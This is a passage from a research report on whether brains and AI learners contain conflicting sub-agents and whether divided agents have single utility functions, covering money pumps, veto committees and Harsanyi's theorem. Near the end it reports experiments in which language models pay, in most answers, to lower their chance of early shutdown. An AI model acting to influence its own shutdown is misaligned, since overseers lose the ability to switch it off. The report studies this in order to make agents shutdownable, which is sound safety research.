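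*Compromising with Compulsion* makes a similar argument about social life and survival, where a one-second delay can be harmful. It predicts that the mind will recognise which kind of game it is in, switch to a ready-made strategy and keep to it until the game is over. The strategies for two games may contradict each other, both in how the person acts and in how they interpret events. This would explain why someone can seem like a different person at work and at home. But only one strategy operates at a time, so the argument explains inconsistency between situations better than conflict within a single situation.

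### Small circuits and containable damage

Kidd also suspects that training is more likely to find small circuits than large ones. A small circuit constrains fewer of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and leaves the rest free, so many more networks contain a given small circuit than a given large one. If a task involves several goals, training might therefore find a small circuit for each goal, and a switch to choose among them, before it finds a single circuit that handles them all.

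In a toy network whose parameters are on-off switches, a circuit that needs ten particular switches in particular positions is present in one of every 2^10 possible networks. Four such circuits, one for each of four goals, and a five-switch selector need 45 switches, so one network in 2^45 contains all of them. If a single circuit for all four goals needs 60 switches, the divided solution is 2^15, or about 33,000, times as common. But if the goals share many steps, the single circuit might need only 35 switches, which would make it 2^10, or about 1,000, times as common as the divided solution.

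So simple counting favours division only if the single circuit is larger than all the small circuits and the selector combined. Kidd requires only that it be significantly larger than each small circuit. The argument is strongest for goals that separate cleanly, and weakest for a brain or network in which every goal uses the same knowledge. Counting also doesn't show which solutions training will reach, because training does not sample networks at random.

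A comment under Kidd's post suggests a task that researchers could make more or less separable. The network receives two groups of numbers and must find the median of them all. If the groups are 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, the network only needs the largest number of the first group and the smallest of the second, whose midpoint is the median, 6.5. If the groups are 1, 6, 11 and 5, 8, 12, the same shortcut gives 8, but the true median is 7. As the groups overlap more, the network has to compare more numbers across them. If Kidd is right, networks should divide when the groups are far apart and stop dividing as they merge, and Kidd expects larger networks to show the effect more strongly. A network that divided equally at every degree of overlap, or never divided, would be evidence against the argument. Whatever the result, a circuit that finds the largest of several numbers is a module rather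 than a sub-agent.

In Kidd's next process, the goals also vary over time. An animal always needs food, but predators appear only now and then, and avoiding them takes different skills. It may be easier for training to add a second system for predators than to rework the one that already handles food. Separate systems also limit harm, because a mutation that damages the hiding system leaves the animal able to feed itself. Kidd leaves open whether the goals have to vary at different times or only have to be separable. If networks became just as modular with fixed goals, variation over time would not be what divides them. Other researchers have run experiments on varying goals.

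The economists Bisin and Iantchev had already modeled damage mathematically. Their 2010 paper, *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, compares two ways of building a brain from three modules. In the unitary design, every module connects with every other, and together they produce one decision. In the modular design, two modules independently recommend an action. The third makes its own estimate of the right action and carries out whichever recommendation is closer to that estimate.

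For example, suppose the actions are numbers and 5 is the best. One advising module outputs 5, but a mutation makes the other output 9. If the third module's own estimate is 6, it selects 5, the closer of the two, and the mutation does no harm. If another mutation shifts that estimate to 8, it selects 9. The modular brain therefore tolerates some damage but not all.

In the model, harmful mutations accumulate over generations, though some are reversed. Every mutation affects the behaviour of a unitary brain. In a modular brain, the number that affect behaviour is no higher than the number in the module with the most mutations. If one module has two mutations and two others have one each, at most two of the four affect behaviour. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment, a population with modular brains eventually grows faster than one with unitary brains, whatever the starting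 numbers, and even if modular brains use no less energy. Internal conflict remains common in the modular population but hardly ever affects behaviour.

The conflict between advisers is useful in an unstable environment. If conditions change without anyone noticing, a population in which everyone follows the old rule does badly. Disagreement between advisers makes individuals behave differently from one another, so some will happen to suit the new conditions. The unitary brain has the advantage of responding more precisely to small changes. Bisin and Iantchev find that the modular design still does better if its own precision is above a critical level, because its energy savings then outweigh its lower precision.

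The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the modular brain limits the effect of damage. It is also about inheritance, so it applies much less directly to a single learner. Mutations are random and mostly harmful, whereas training adjusts a network to reduce its errors or increase its reward. A hedge that helps a population survive can't benefit one individual in the same way. The modules also conflict without being sub-agents, since the broken adviser isn't pursuing anything. It recommends the wrong action because a mutation changed it and there is little selection pressure to change it back.

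### Other agents and inner opponents

Two of Kidd's processes could produce parts that really have their own goals, but each depends on a doubtful step. One, which Kidd calls ecology internalization, begins with the need to predict other people. An early human who wanted to know how a dispute over food would end had to consider several people, each trying to anticipate the others. A fixed rule about how they behave would often fail, because two neighbours might share food when it was plentiful but compete for it when it was scarce. Kidd suggests that a brain might do better with compact models of the people involved, which it could run for whatever situation came up. If these models became part of how the brain makes its own choices, the person would act as if a committee were in charge.

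A learner's models of others would be strong candidates for sub-agents, because a good model of a greedy neighbour has to search for ways of getting more food. But a learner can predict a goal without adopting it, just as a chess player can work out what the opponent wants without trying to lose. Kidd lists as an open question when a model that a brain uses for prediction would begin to influence its values. To test for this influence, researchers could change the goals that a learner attributes to others, keep everything relevant to its own interests the same, and see whether its choices change. If they never do, modelling others does not divide the learner, however detailed the models are.

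Kidd also expects the effect to depend on how many people the learner has to predict. A learner may need a model of each person to predict three traders, but it can use averages to predict a whole economy. Internal agents should therefore disappear, perhaps abruptly, as the number of people grows.

The other process relies on opposition improving performance. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them, and both improve. Companies similarly hire people to attack their own systems and find the flaws. Kidd argues that training will tend to produce internal opponents if they improve performance enough and the learner's architecture allows them.

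However, a person set up the opposition in these examples. People usually also design the division in an actor-critic learner, which Kidd mentions as a possible model of the brain. One part of it chooses actions and another estimates how good the results will be. Kidd asks whether such a system would ever arise spontaneously. To test this, researchers could give a plain reinforcement learner plenty of spare capacity and a task where self-criticism increases reward, then look for an internal critic. Finding none across many such tasks would undermine the argument. The critic in an actor-critic learner is a module rather than a sub-agent, because it estimates the same reward that the actor is trained to increase. An internal fault-finder rewarded only for finding faults would be closer to a sub-agent, especially if it kept objecting when the whole learner needed to act.

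### Conflict in the best possible design

The arguments so far concern what selection or training is likely to find. Another question is which design would be best, given the limits on any brain. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, an optimal system with a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. Conflict can therefore arise within a collective even if natural selection acts only on the collective as a whole.

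An optimal system can contain selfish agents, so we can't assume, as people often do, that evolution would have eliminated conflicting agents from brains. But this does not mean that most optimal systems contain selfish agents, or that an animal or network would find such a design by learning from reward.

A model with a different kind of limit shows how the best design can have many parts and no selfish ones. In Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, each unit has a default policy q, which gives the odds of each action before the unit looks at the situation. After looking, it changes to a policy P. The change has a cost, and the unit maximises

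⟨U⟩ − (1/β) · D(P‖q)

Here ⟨U⟩ is the average utility of the unit's actions. D(P‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities depart from the default, averaged over situations. A higher β means a smaller penalty for processing information. At β = 0 the unit always follows its default, and as β grows without limit the unit becomes perfectly rational. For any value in between, the best policy multiplies the default probability of each action by e^(β × utility) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

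A small example shows why several limited units may do better than one. Suppose there are four equally common situations, each with a different correct action. Always choosing correctly requires two bits of information, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions. A unit that can process only one bit on average can choose correctly at most about 81% of the time. Suppose instead that a coordinator sorts the situations into two pairs, and each pair has its own specialist. The coordinator uses one bit to choose the specialist, the specialist uses one bit to choose the action, and the system is always right.

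Gottwald and Braun calculated the best performance of many such arrangements. Across a wide range of tasks and limits, specialists under coordinating units generally did better than other structures. The advantage comes from the limit on each unit. In the small case, a single unit that could process two bits would be right every time without help. So the result supports division only where building several small units takes fewer resources than building one large one.

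All the units in this model serve the same utility function. The coordinator values a specialist by the utility it can achieve, minus a penalty for the processing still to come. Specialists differ in their default policies and in the situations they receive, but none has an aim that could conflict with the aim of the whole. Gottwald and Braun call the units agents, but in this report's vocabulary they are modules. If the coordinator sent a specialist the wrong kind of situation, the specialist's strong habits would lead to mistakes that might look like stubbornness.

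Conflict appears when the parts have both different information and different goals. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2012) treats the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among systems working on different tasks. The systems compete, and only each system has information about its own needs, so the coordinator can't rely on their requests. The best rule is to cap what each system may receive and to lower the cap as the others request more. The model explains how a brain could manage competition between systems, but it assumes that they compete and doesn't explain why.

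*Evolution of Self Control* (Jimenez Gomez, 2023) derives a difference in goals. In the model, evolution is an employer with two employees: System 1, which stands for automatic processes, and System 2, which stands for deliberate thought. System 2 has information that the employer lacks, but its utility can't reflect everything that matters. The employer can get arbitrarily close to the best outcome by biasing System 2's utility and giving it limited self-control. This bias puts the two systems in conflict. Because System 2 has its own goals, it is a much better candidate for a sub-agent than one of Gottwald and Braun's specialists. But the model assumes two systems from the start, so it explains only why they would disagree, not why there are two.

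Limits on a brain can also produce irrational behaviour without any inner rivalry. Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, define systematic mistakes as those an organism makes repeatedly and predictably, and not because of uncertainty or missing information. They prove that for almost all behavioural tasks and a wide range of limits on network complexity, even the best possible decision-maker will make such mistakes.

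An animal might repeat the same costly mistake because its brain is too small to store the correct rule, and an observer might wrongly suspect a sub-agent with its own agenda. Ten yes-or-no facts, for example, can describe 1,024 situations, which allow 2^1024 possible rules for when to act. A brain with room for only 200 bits of instructions can represent at most 2^200 of these rules. For nearly every task, the correct rule won't fit, so the brain has to use one that gives the wrong answer in the same situations every time.

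### Conflict without separate parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like learning algorithms, offers a simpler account of conflict in a comment under *Selection processes for subagents*. He argues that nobody can have a preference about a whole future state of the world, because it is too complicated to fit into anyone's head. People have preferences about thoughts, and a thought covers only some aspects of the future. The same future can therefore be attractive when a person thinks about one aspect and unpleasant when they think about another.

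Someone deciding whether to swim in a cold lake with friends may want to go when they think about the friends but not when they think about the water. They may change their mind several times on the way, although nothing about the lake has changed. One learning system could have attached a good value to the thought of friends and a bad value to the thought of cold water, so the conflict doesn't require separate agents.

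This also explains why a preference can look like an agent. Byrnes assumes that the mind can start from any preference and work backwards to actions that would satisfy it. If the thought of cold water is unpleasant enough, the same planner that arranged the trip may come up with a wetsuit, a later date or a convincing excuse. The dislike of cold then seems to pursue its aim by varied means, even when this harms the person's friendships. Calling the dislike a sub-agent is reasonable as a figure of speech, but all the planning comes from a system that also serves every other preference.

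Removing a single preference would not easily distinguish Byrnes's account from one with real sub-agents. Someone who got used to cold water would lose the dislike and keep their other preferences, which is also what would happen if a sub-agent were removed. Damaging the planner would be more informative. If all of a person's preferences use the same planner, the damage should make the person less resourceful in pursuing every one of them, whereas a real sub-agent with its own planner should keep finding new routes to its goal. Another test is to shift the person's attention. On Byrnes's account, a preference should lose its influence when the person stops thinking about the aspect of the swim it concerns, while an independent sub-agent could keep working against the swim in the background.

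Shard theory can be reinterpreted this way because its shards also share a world model and a planner. Much of its account of the baby would still hold if the juice-shard were only a high value attached to thoughts of juice. Kidd's fight-or-flee planners are harder to reinterpret because they must work on different problems at the same time, but their goals don't conflict.

Byrnes's account also implies that a learner can be incoherent without containing more than one agent. The swimmer has one learning system and one planner, but may accept an invitation that mentions the friends and decline one that mentions the water, even when both describe the same afternoon. Those choices would not fit a single utility function over outcomes.

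## Whether a divided agent can have a single utility function

The swimmer's choices fit no single utility function, but this may not harm the swimmer. Decision theorists usually expect capable agents to have a utility function because they expect an agent without one to lose things it wants, and then to change until the losses stop. So whether a divided agent ends up with one utility function depends on what it loses by being divided, and on whether anything in the agent or its training responds to those losses.

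### Cycles and gaps

The academic who swapped job contracts in a circle lost $60 to a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences is vulnerable to this because at every step it prefers the next option enough to pay for the swap. If it notices its losses, it has a reason to drop at least one of the preferences in the cycle.

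This argument does not apply to incomplete preferences. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Nobody can lead this agent through a cycle of trades, because it refuses the first one.

An agent like this has no preference between the two pizzas, but it isn't indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and still has none when the Oslo job pays an extra €100 a year. If they had been indifferent, any improvement to one job would have made them prefer it. Their preferences have a gap, which no utility function can represent. The function would have to assign the Lisbon job the same number as both versions of the Oslo job, but the person prefers the version with the extra €100.

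An agent with a gap in its preferences can still lose out if it chooses carelessly. Someone who holds the better Oslo offer might swap it for Lisbon, then swap Lisbon for the worse Oslo offer, losing €100 a year without ever acting against a preference. But unlike the academic, they have no preference that leads them to make either swap. Wentworth's agent avoids this loss by staying where it is unless it has a positive reason to move.

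### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth's main result is that a committee of utility maximisers can reproduce such preferences exactly, provided that each member can veto any trade that lowers its own utility. This holds if there are finitely many options and no series of trades the agent would accept leads back to the option it started with.

An agent that likes pizza toppings and never gives one up can be represented as a committee of two, where one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. If the options are plain, mushroom, pepperoni and a pizza with both, the two members approve any move that only adds toppings. The pepperoni member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse.

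The minimum number of committee members needed is the order dimension of the graph. An agent that can rank all its options has order dimension 1, so its committee has one member, which is the ordinary case of a single utility function. The agent with two toppings has order dimension 2. With three toppings, none of which it would give up for another, it needs three members, and so on. An agent with infinitely many options may need infinitely many members.

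The theorem shows that a committee fits the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains a committee or what the members would want. In the example, we could replace the two single-minded members with two who like both toppings but disagree about which is better, and the new committee would approve and block exactly the same swaps. The agent could also make the same choices without a committee, by following a single rule of accepting a pizza only if it has every topping the agent already has.

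Wentworth goes further and would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with one another. The theorem gives little support for this. It also covers only one kind of arbitration, a committee with vetoes. Such a committee always keeps the current state when its members disagree, unlike the lottery in Sotala's robot.

### How a market's choices depend on its past

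Wentworth's best example of a real system with gaps in its preferences is a financial market. Nobody can reliably extract free money from an efficient market, so it should be coherent in the weak sense. But in general it has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which outsiders who see only prices can't observe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana always spends 80% of her wealth on wheat and 20% on oil, and Ben does the opposite. If each has $100, the market spends $100 on wheat. If Ana then wins $50 from Ben in a bet, the market spends $130 on wheat at the same prices. If Ben wins the $50 instead, it spends $70. The market can't prefer one division of wealth to the other, because the trader who would lose money would veto the transfer.

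The same trick handles any preference that depends on the past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, and Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. If we treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different options, the inconsistency disappears, but it leaves a gap between two options that the traveller can never swap directly.

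Like a market, a reward learner has a hidden state that affects its choices. In shard theory, past rewards determine how strongly each shard bids, so two learners in the same situation may choose differently because they were first rewarded for different things. However, training can weaken a shard without its agreement, while a trader in a market loses only money he agreed to risk.

### The contract

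Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, persuaded by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee with vetoes wastes opportunities, and that its members would therefore agree to give up some of their vetoes. The example uses the two writers' own tastes in pizza:

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
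|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

David and John share one pizza. Someone occasionally offers to swap it for a different one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

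Under the contract, John gives up his veto on anchovy and David gives up his veto on pepperoni. Replacing mushroom with anchovy raises David's utility by 2 and lowers John's by 1. Replacing anchovy with pepperoni raises John's utility by 2 and lowers David's by 1. If each swap happens once, both men gain 1. Together they now rank every pizza, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

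The two kinds of swap may not happen equally often, however. Suppose that the pair start with cheese and receive four offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. We can work out how often they finish with each pizza:

| Outcome after four offers | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | John gives up the veto, David does so with probability 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
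| Mushroom | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Pepperoni | 18.0% | 25.4% | 20.7% |
| Anchovy | 10.5% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Sausage | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| David's average utility | 3.44 | 3.42 | 3.47 |
| John's average utility | 3.44 | 3.56 | 3.47 |

The plain contract gives up too many anchovy pizzas, which leaves David slightly worse off, so David wouldn't sign it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw at signing that decides whether David loses the veto. With the right odds, the pair get anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer.

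They generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another but lacks a preference between either of these and some third option. Such an agent can always fill in its missing preferences, possibly at random, in a way that improves its results as judged by its original preferences. An agent with no such trio of options can sort its options into ranked groups, with no preferences inside a group, and the rank of each group serves as a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximiser is stable, because any other agent can gain by committing itself to more complete preferences.

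### Looking ahead instead of signing

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replies that the pizza committee loses only because it compares each new pizza with the current one and ignores what might come next. Suppose the two members have mushroom and know that someone will offer them anchovy for it, then pepperoni for the anchovy. A committee that looked ahead would accept both swaps, because together they lead from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members want. It would need no contract to do this, and it would still have no preference between anchovy and mushroom.

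Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should reject any series of trades if another available series would be at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and should otherwise choose freely. In the case of the two jobs, this means never settling for an option worse than one already turned down. Someone who gave up the better Oslo offer for Lisbon would refuse to swap Lisbon for the worse Oslo offer. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, because they had none between Lisbon and Oslo.

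This creates a dilemma for the money-pump argument. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the loss and keep its preference gaps, while one that doesn't never finds out that it missed anything. The loss then gives it no reason to change, just as failing to buy a winning lottery ticket gives people no reason to change their tastes.

One objection is that agents seldom know which offers are coming. When John and David hear about the anchovy, they may not know whether pepperoni will follow. Thornley answers that the agent only needs probabilities. If pepperoni follows half the time, then accepting the anchovy is a gamble, which the agent can compare with keeping the mushroom. It may have a gap between these options too, in which case neither choice is a mistake by its own standards. Critics find this unsatisfying, since someone who ends up with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni will regret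 it.

Another objection is that the rule fills in the gaps anyway, only more slowly. Each time the agent chooses between two options it could not compare, it rules out some later choices, and after enough decisions it may act just like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley replies that this would take a very wide range of choices and may never happen. But Thornley concedes that the agent has no reason to protect its gaps. An agent normally has a reason to protect its preferences, because changed preferences would lead it to do things it now dislikes, whereas anything it did after filling a gap would be something it doesn't mind now.

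### Petersen's proof

Petersen (2023) formalizes the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent in the proofs first sets aside every plan that is worse than another available plan. It then avoids any remaining plan that is worse than one it could have followed earlier, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

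The proof covers agents that make a new plan at every step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. It also covers agents that reason backwards from the end of the decision, without that condition. The theorems therefore refute the claim that gaps alone force an agent into dominated strategies.

It is harder to prove that the gaps in the agent's preferences last. Petersen argues that they survive if the agent knows in advance every choice it might face, but the argument is conceptual and not a theorem. There are proofs for the case where new choices come as a surprise. If those choices bring no new outcomes, the agent's freedom of choice doesn't shrink. If they do bring new outcomes, some gaps may close, but only up to a limit. For example, suppose an agent can compare two outcomes only if they involve the same shutdown time, and then prefers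 the one with more coins. However many choices it faces, it will remain free to choose among the best outcomes for each shutdown time.

This limit depends on Petersen's assumption that if an agent can compare X with Y, and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The pizza preferences violate this assumption because John and David can compare mushroom with sausage and sausage with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy. The limit on how far their gaps might close therefore doesn't apply to them, though the proof that they need not lose anything still does.

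Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the start, when it picks one plan from many acceptable ones. From then on, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favoured that plan. Petersen replied that picking a plan is not the same as preferring it, since the same agent might pick a different one if it started again. Both descriptions are accurate. The agent's next move depends on the plan it chose, but what it would do if it started again depends on all the plans it was willing to choose.

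### When the members can't agree

Contracts can also fail, as deals between people do, because each party has private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary and unsubsidised way of trading will complete every sale that would benefit both. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best procedure completes the sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. Similarly, David might exaggerate the pleasure of anchovy to get better terms, and the deal might collapse. This problem would be serious in a brain where each system alone knows its needs, as Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo assume, and milder between shards that share one model of the world.

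Members may also disagree about the future. Suppose David expects three chances to replace anchovy with pepperoni for every chance to replace mushroom with anchovy, while John expects only one of the former for every two of the latter. Let John give up his veto with probability x and David with probability y. David gains 2 from each move to anchovy and loses 1 from each move to pepperoni, so he will sign only if 2x is greater than 3y. John loses 1 from each move to anchovy and gains 2 from each move to pepperoni, but expects half as many moves to pepperoni, so he will sign only if y is greater than x. No pair of probabilities satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the problem and suggest that members who disagree could bet with each other or sell each other insurance instead.

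Irreversible choices are another obstacle. If two people are dying on an island and a boat can rescue only one, neither will agree to stay, and no later trade can compensate the one who does. Wentworth and Lorell's argument depends on a chain of swaps that could actually happen. Without one, filling in the missing preferences brings no improvement, so the committee has no reason to change.

### Whether a habit could sign a contract

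The contract requires its members to foresee a series of offers, estimate how often each kind will come, agree on odds, and then keep the agreement even when doing so is to their disadvantage. A habit formed by reward does none of this. A habit of refusing to trade anchovy for pepperoni, for example, responds only to the current offer and cannot take future ones into account. Even a full sub-agent with its own planner would need something to make it keep the agreement after receiving its share.

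Wentworth and Lorell recognise that it is strange for members to ignore the future when trading but consider it when signing. They suggest that something else might do the signing, such as a designer, evolution or the training process. This is much more plausible for a reward learner. Suppose that the learner's reward is David's utility plus John's. It earns an average of 6.88 over the four offers in the table with both vetoes in place, and 6.98 without them. Training will therefore tend to weaken both vetoes, although neither David nor John has agreed to anything. Similarly, reinforcement taught a manager in Sotala's robot to support the cooking without any awareness that it had an ally.

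Unlike a contract, a merger of this kind does not need the members' consent. Dropping both vetoes earns more total reward than the randomised contract, which averages 6.94, so training removes them. But this leaves David with less than he had under the vetoes, so members who had to consent would have refused. Training moves the learner towards whatever the reward measures, and the parts' original aims matter only as far as they affect the reward.

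The pressure may also be weak. Dropping the vetoes raises the reward by only about 1.5%, a difference that noise in training could easily hide, especially if the two habits are seldom active together. And if separate signals train the two parts, as the two kinds of dopamine signal may do in mice, training could strengthen the vetoes instead, because a part that learned only from David's utility would be punished for every anchovy pizza it gave up. Something outside the learner, such as evolution, would then have to merge the two parts.

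Thornley points out that even an outside process doesn't always gain by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted learner has no preference between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved version of A. The other half, choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. If the learner chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. A fixed preference would help only if one kind of opportunity were more common. If improved versions of A came up 60% of the time, always choosing B would reduce the chance of missing an improvement to 40%.

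This example leaves the values of A and B open, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes can be compared. Such a reward therefore pushes a learner towards complete preferences, at least in the situations it encounters in training. A designer who wants a learner with lasting gaps in its preferences has to build an unusual reward.

### Training an agent to lack a preference

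Thornley proposes training AI agents to have such gaps, with preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Such an agent should do its task well however long it runs, and should not give anything up to change how long that is. By contrast, an agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers to stop has a reason to get itself switched off.

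Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delayed the end of the run. The agents went through the same grid many times, and the reward for each run was

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the value of the coins collected, m is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run eight times out of ten. Another long run then earns 0.73 times the normal reward, and a short run earns 1.37 times. The agent can't tell which runs came before, so its best policy is to choose a length at random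 and then collect as many coins as it can, which is roughly what the agents learned to do.

A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), tested the method on neural networks. It measured how evenly the agents chose between lengths on grids they had not seen, on a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. Agents with the special reward scored about 0.75, and also collected 11% to 17% more of the coins available in runs of the length they chose. The researchers suspect that the randomness kept these agents from memorising the training grids.

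They also trained four language models on written choices. A typical question offers shutdown after 50,000 steps with a report that scores 5, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9, along with a worse report at each length. After training, the models nearly always chose one of the two better reports. They scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for how evenly they split their choices between the two lengths, on a test where a perfectly even chooser would average about 0.90. Because the models mix the two lengths even though one report scores much higher, this looks like a preferential gap between the lengths rather than indifference.

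The comparison models are at least as informative about reinforcement learning in general. In all four, training with an ordinary reward made the choice of length less even. In Qwen3-14B, the score fell from 0.23 to 0.03. We should expect this if ordinary reward closes gaps.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept a lower score to change when they were likely to be shut down. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of being shut down early, when its report would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, when its report would score 9. It can write a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the work lowers its score by 2 in either case. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, so a model that maximised its expected score would write it. A model with no preference between shorter and longer runs would not, because the script lowers its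 score whether the shutdown comes early or late.

| Model | Pays to influence shutdown, ordinary reward | Pays to influence shutdown, special reward | Ordinary reward, small expected gain | Special reward, small expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

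The special training moved every model in the intended direction, but on the main test all of them still paid in most of their answers. They learned to mix lengths when asked to choose one, but mostly kept maximising the expected score when the question took a different form. The researchers rule out the simplest alternative, that training merely made the models more random, because the models still wrote the script at least 95% of the time when it improved the score at some length and lowered it at none. These figures replace the results published in April 2026, which reported near-perfect evenness for a single language model. In October, Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the options had partly driven some of their earlier results, and they reran the experiments with the order randomised.

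Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to what such an agent gives up. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 100, while one that chooses evenly averages 50.5. The experimenters' measure of usefulness gives both a perfect score, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. The agent that chooses evenly isn't following a dominated strategy, since it doesn't prefer the 100 coins to the 1. It is coherent in the weak sense, but its owner gets about half as many coins on average.

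Whether these agents have a utility function depends on what we count as an outcome. If an outcome is a single run, their preferences have gaps and they have no utility function. If it is a whole batch of 32 runs, they are trying to maximise one number, as any reinforcement learner does. We could describe each agent as a committee with one member for each shutdown time, but it was trained as a single network with a single reward.

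### Adding up the members' utilities

In 1955, John Harsanyi proved what form a group's utility function must take under certain assumptions. Suppose that every member's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that the group's preferences meet them too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever benefits some members and harms none, all the weights are positive.

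The group's utility has to be a sum of its members' utilities, as a coin flip between anchovy and pepperoni pizza shows. David's expected utility for the flip is 2.5 and John's is 2. The group's utility for the flip must be halfway between its utilities for the two pizzas. If the group adds its members' utilities, anchovy is worth 4, pepperoni 5 and the flip 4.5, which is halfway. If it multiplies them, anchovy is worth 3, pepperoni 6 and the flip 5, which is above the halfway value of 4.5.

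With equal weights, the sums are 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy and 8 for sausage, which gives the same ranking as David and John's contract. The ranking stays the same as long as David's weight is more than half of John's and less than twice John's. If David's weight is exactly twice John's, anchovy and pepperoni tie at 7, and the randomised contract in the earlier table becomes one of the best available plans.

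More generally, if a group can randomise among its plans and its members agree on the probabilities, then every plan that no other plan dominates maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. So once a divided agent has settled on an undominated plan for everything it will ever face, its behaviour fits a utility function, as Wentworth claims. But the weights depend on which plan it happened to pick, and if it started again it might pick a plan with different weights, as Petersen claims.

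Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that a divided agent will have a utility function, because it assumes the group's preferences are already complete. It also doesn't determine the weights. And a group might reasonably reject one of the theorem's conditions. If two children want the same toy, their parents may think tossing a coin is better than giving the toy to either child outright. A weighted sum of the children's utilities can never rank the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes.

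Arbitration by adding up the members' values automatically satisfies the theorem. A rat whose action values are the sum of a food part and a shock part acts on one utility function, however separate the parts are. A shared planner that adds up the bids of several shards would too, provided each shard's bids stayed consistent across situations. Vetoes and lotteries don't combine values by adding them, so whether an agent has a single utility function depends more on how its parts combine than on how many there are.

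### Members as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo ask when every member would gain from joining a group. They describe an agent by the probability it gives to each possible outcome, and treat the logarithm of that probability as the agent's utility for the outcome. They chose this measure because language models are trained to maximise the log-probability of text. A member gains if its expected utility is higher when the group chooses the outcome than when the member chooses alone.

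The two standard ways to combine the members' probabilities are linear and logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling takes their weighted average, which is equivalent to picking one member at random, with the weights as the odds, and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities together, with the weights as exponents, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This corresponds to adding up the members' utilities, and many neural networks do something equivalent when they add up scores in their final layer. It also gives each member a soft veto, because an outcome that any member considers nearly impossible gets very little probability.

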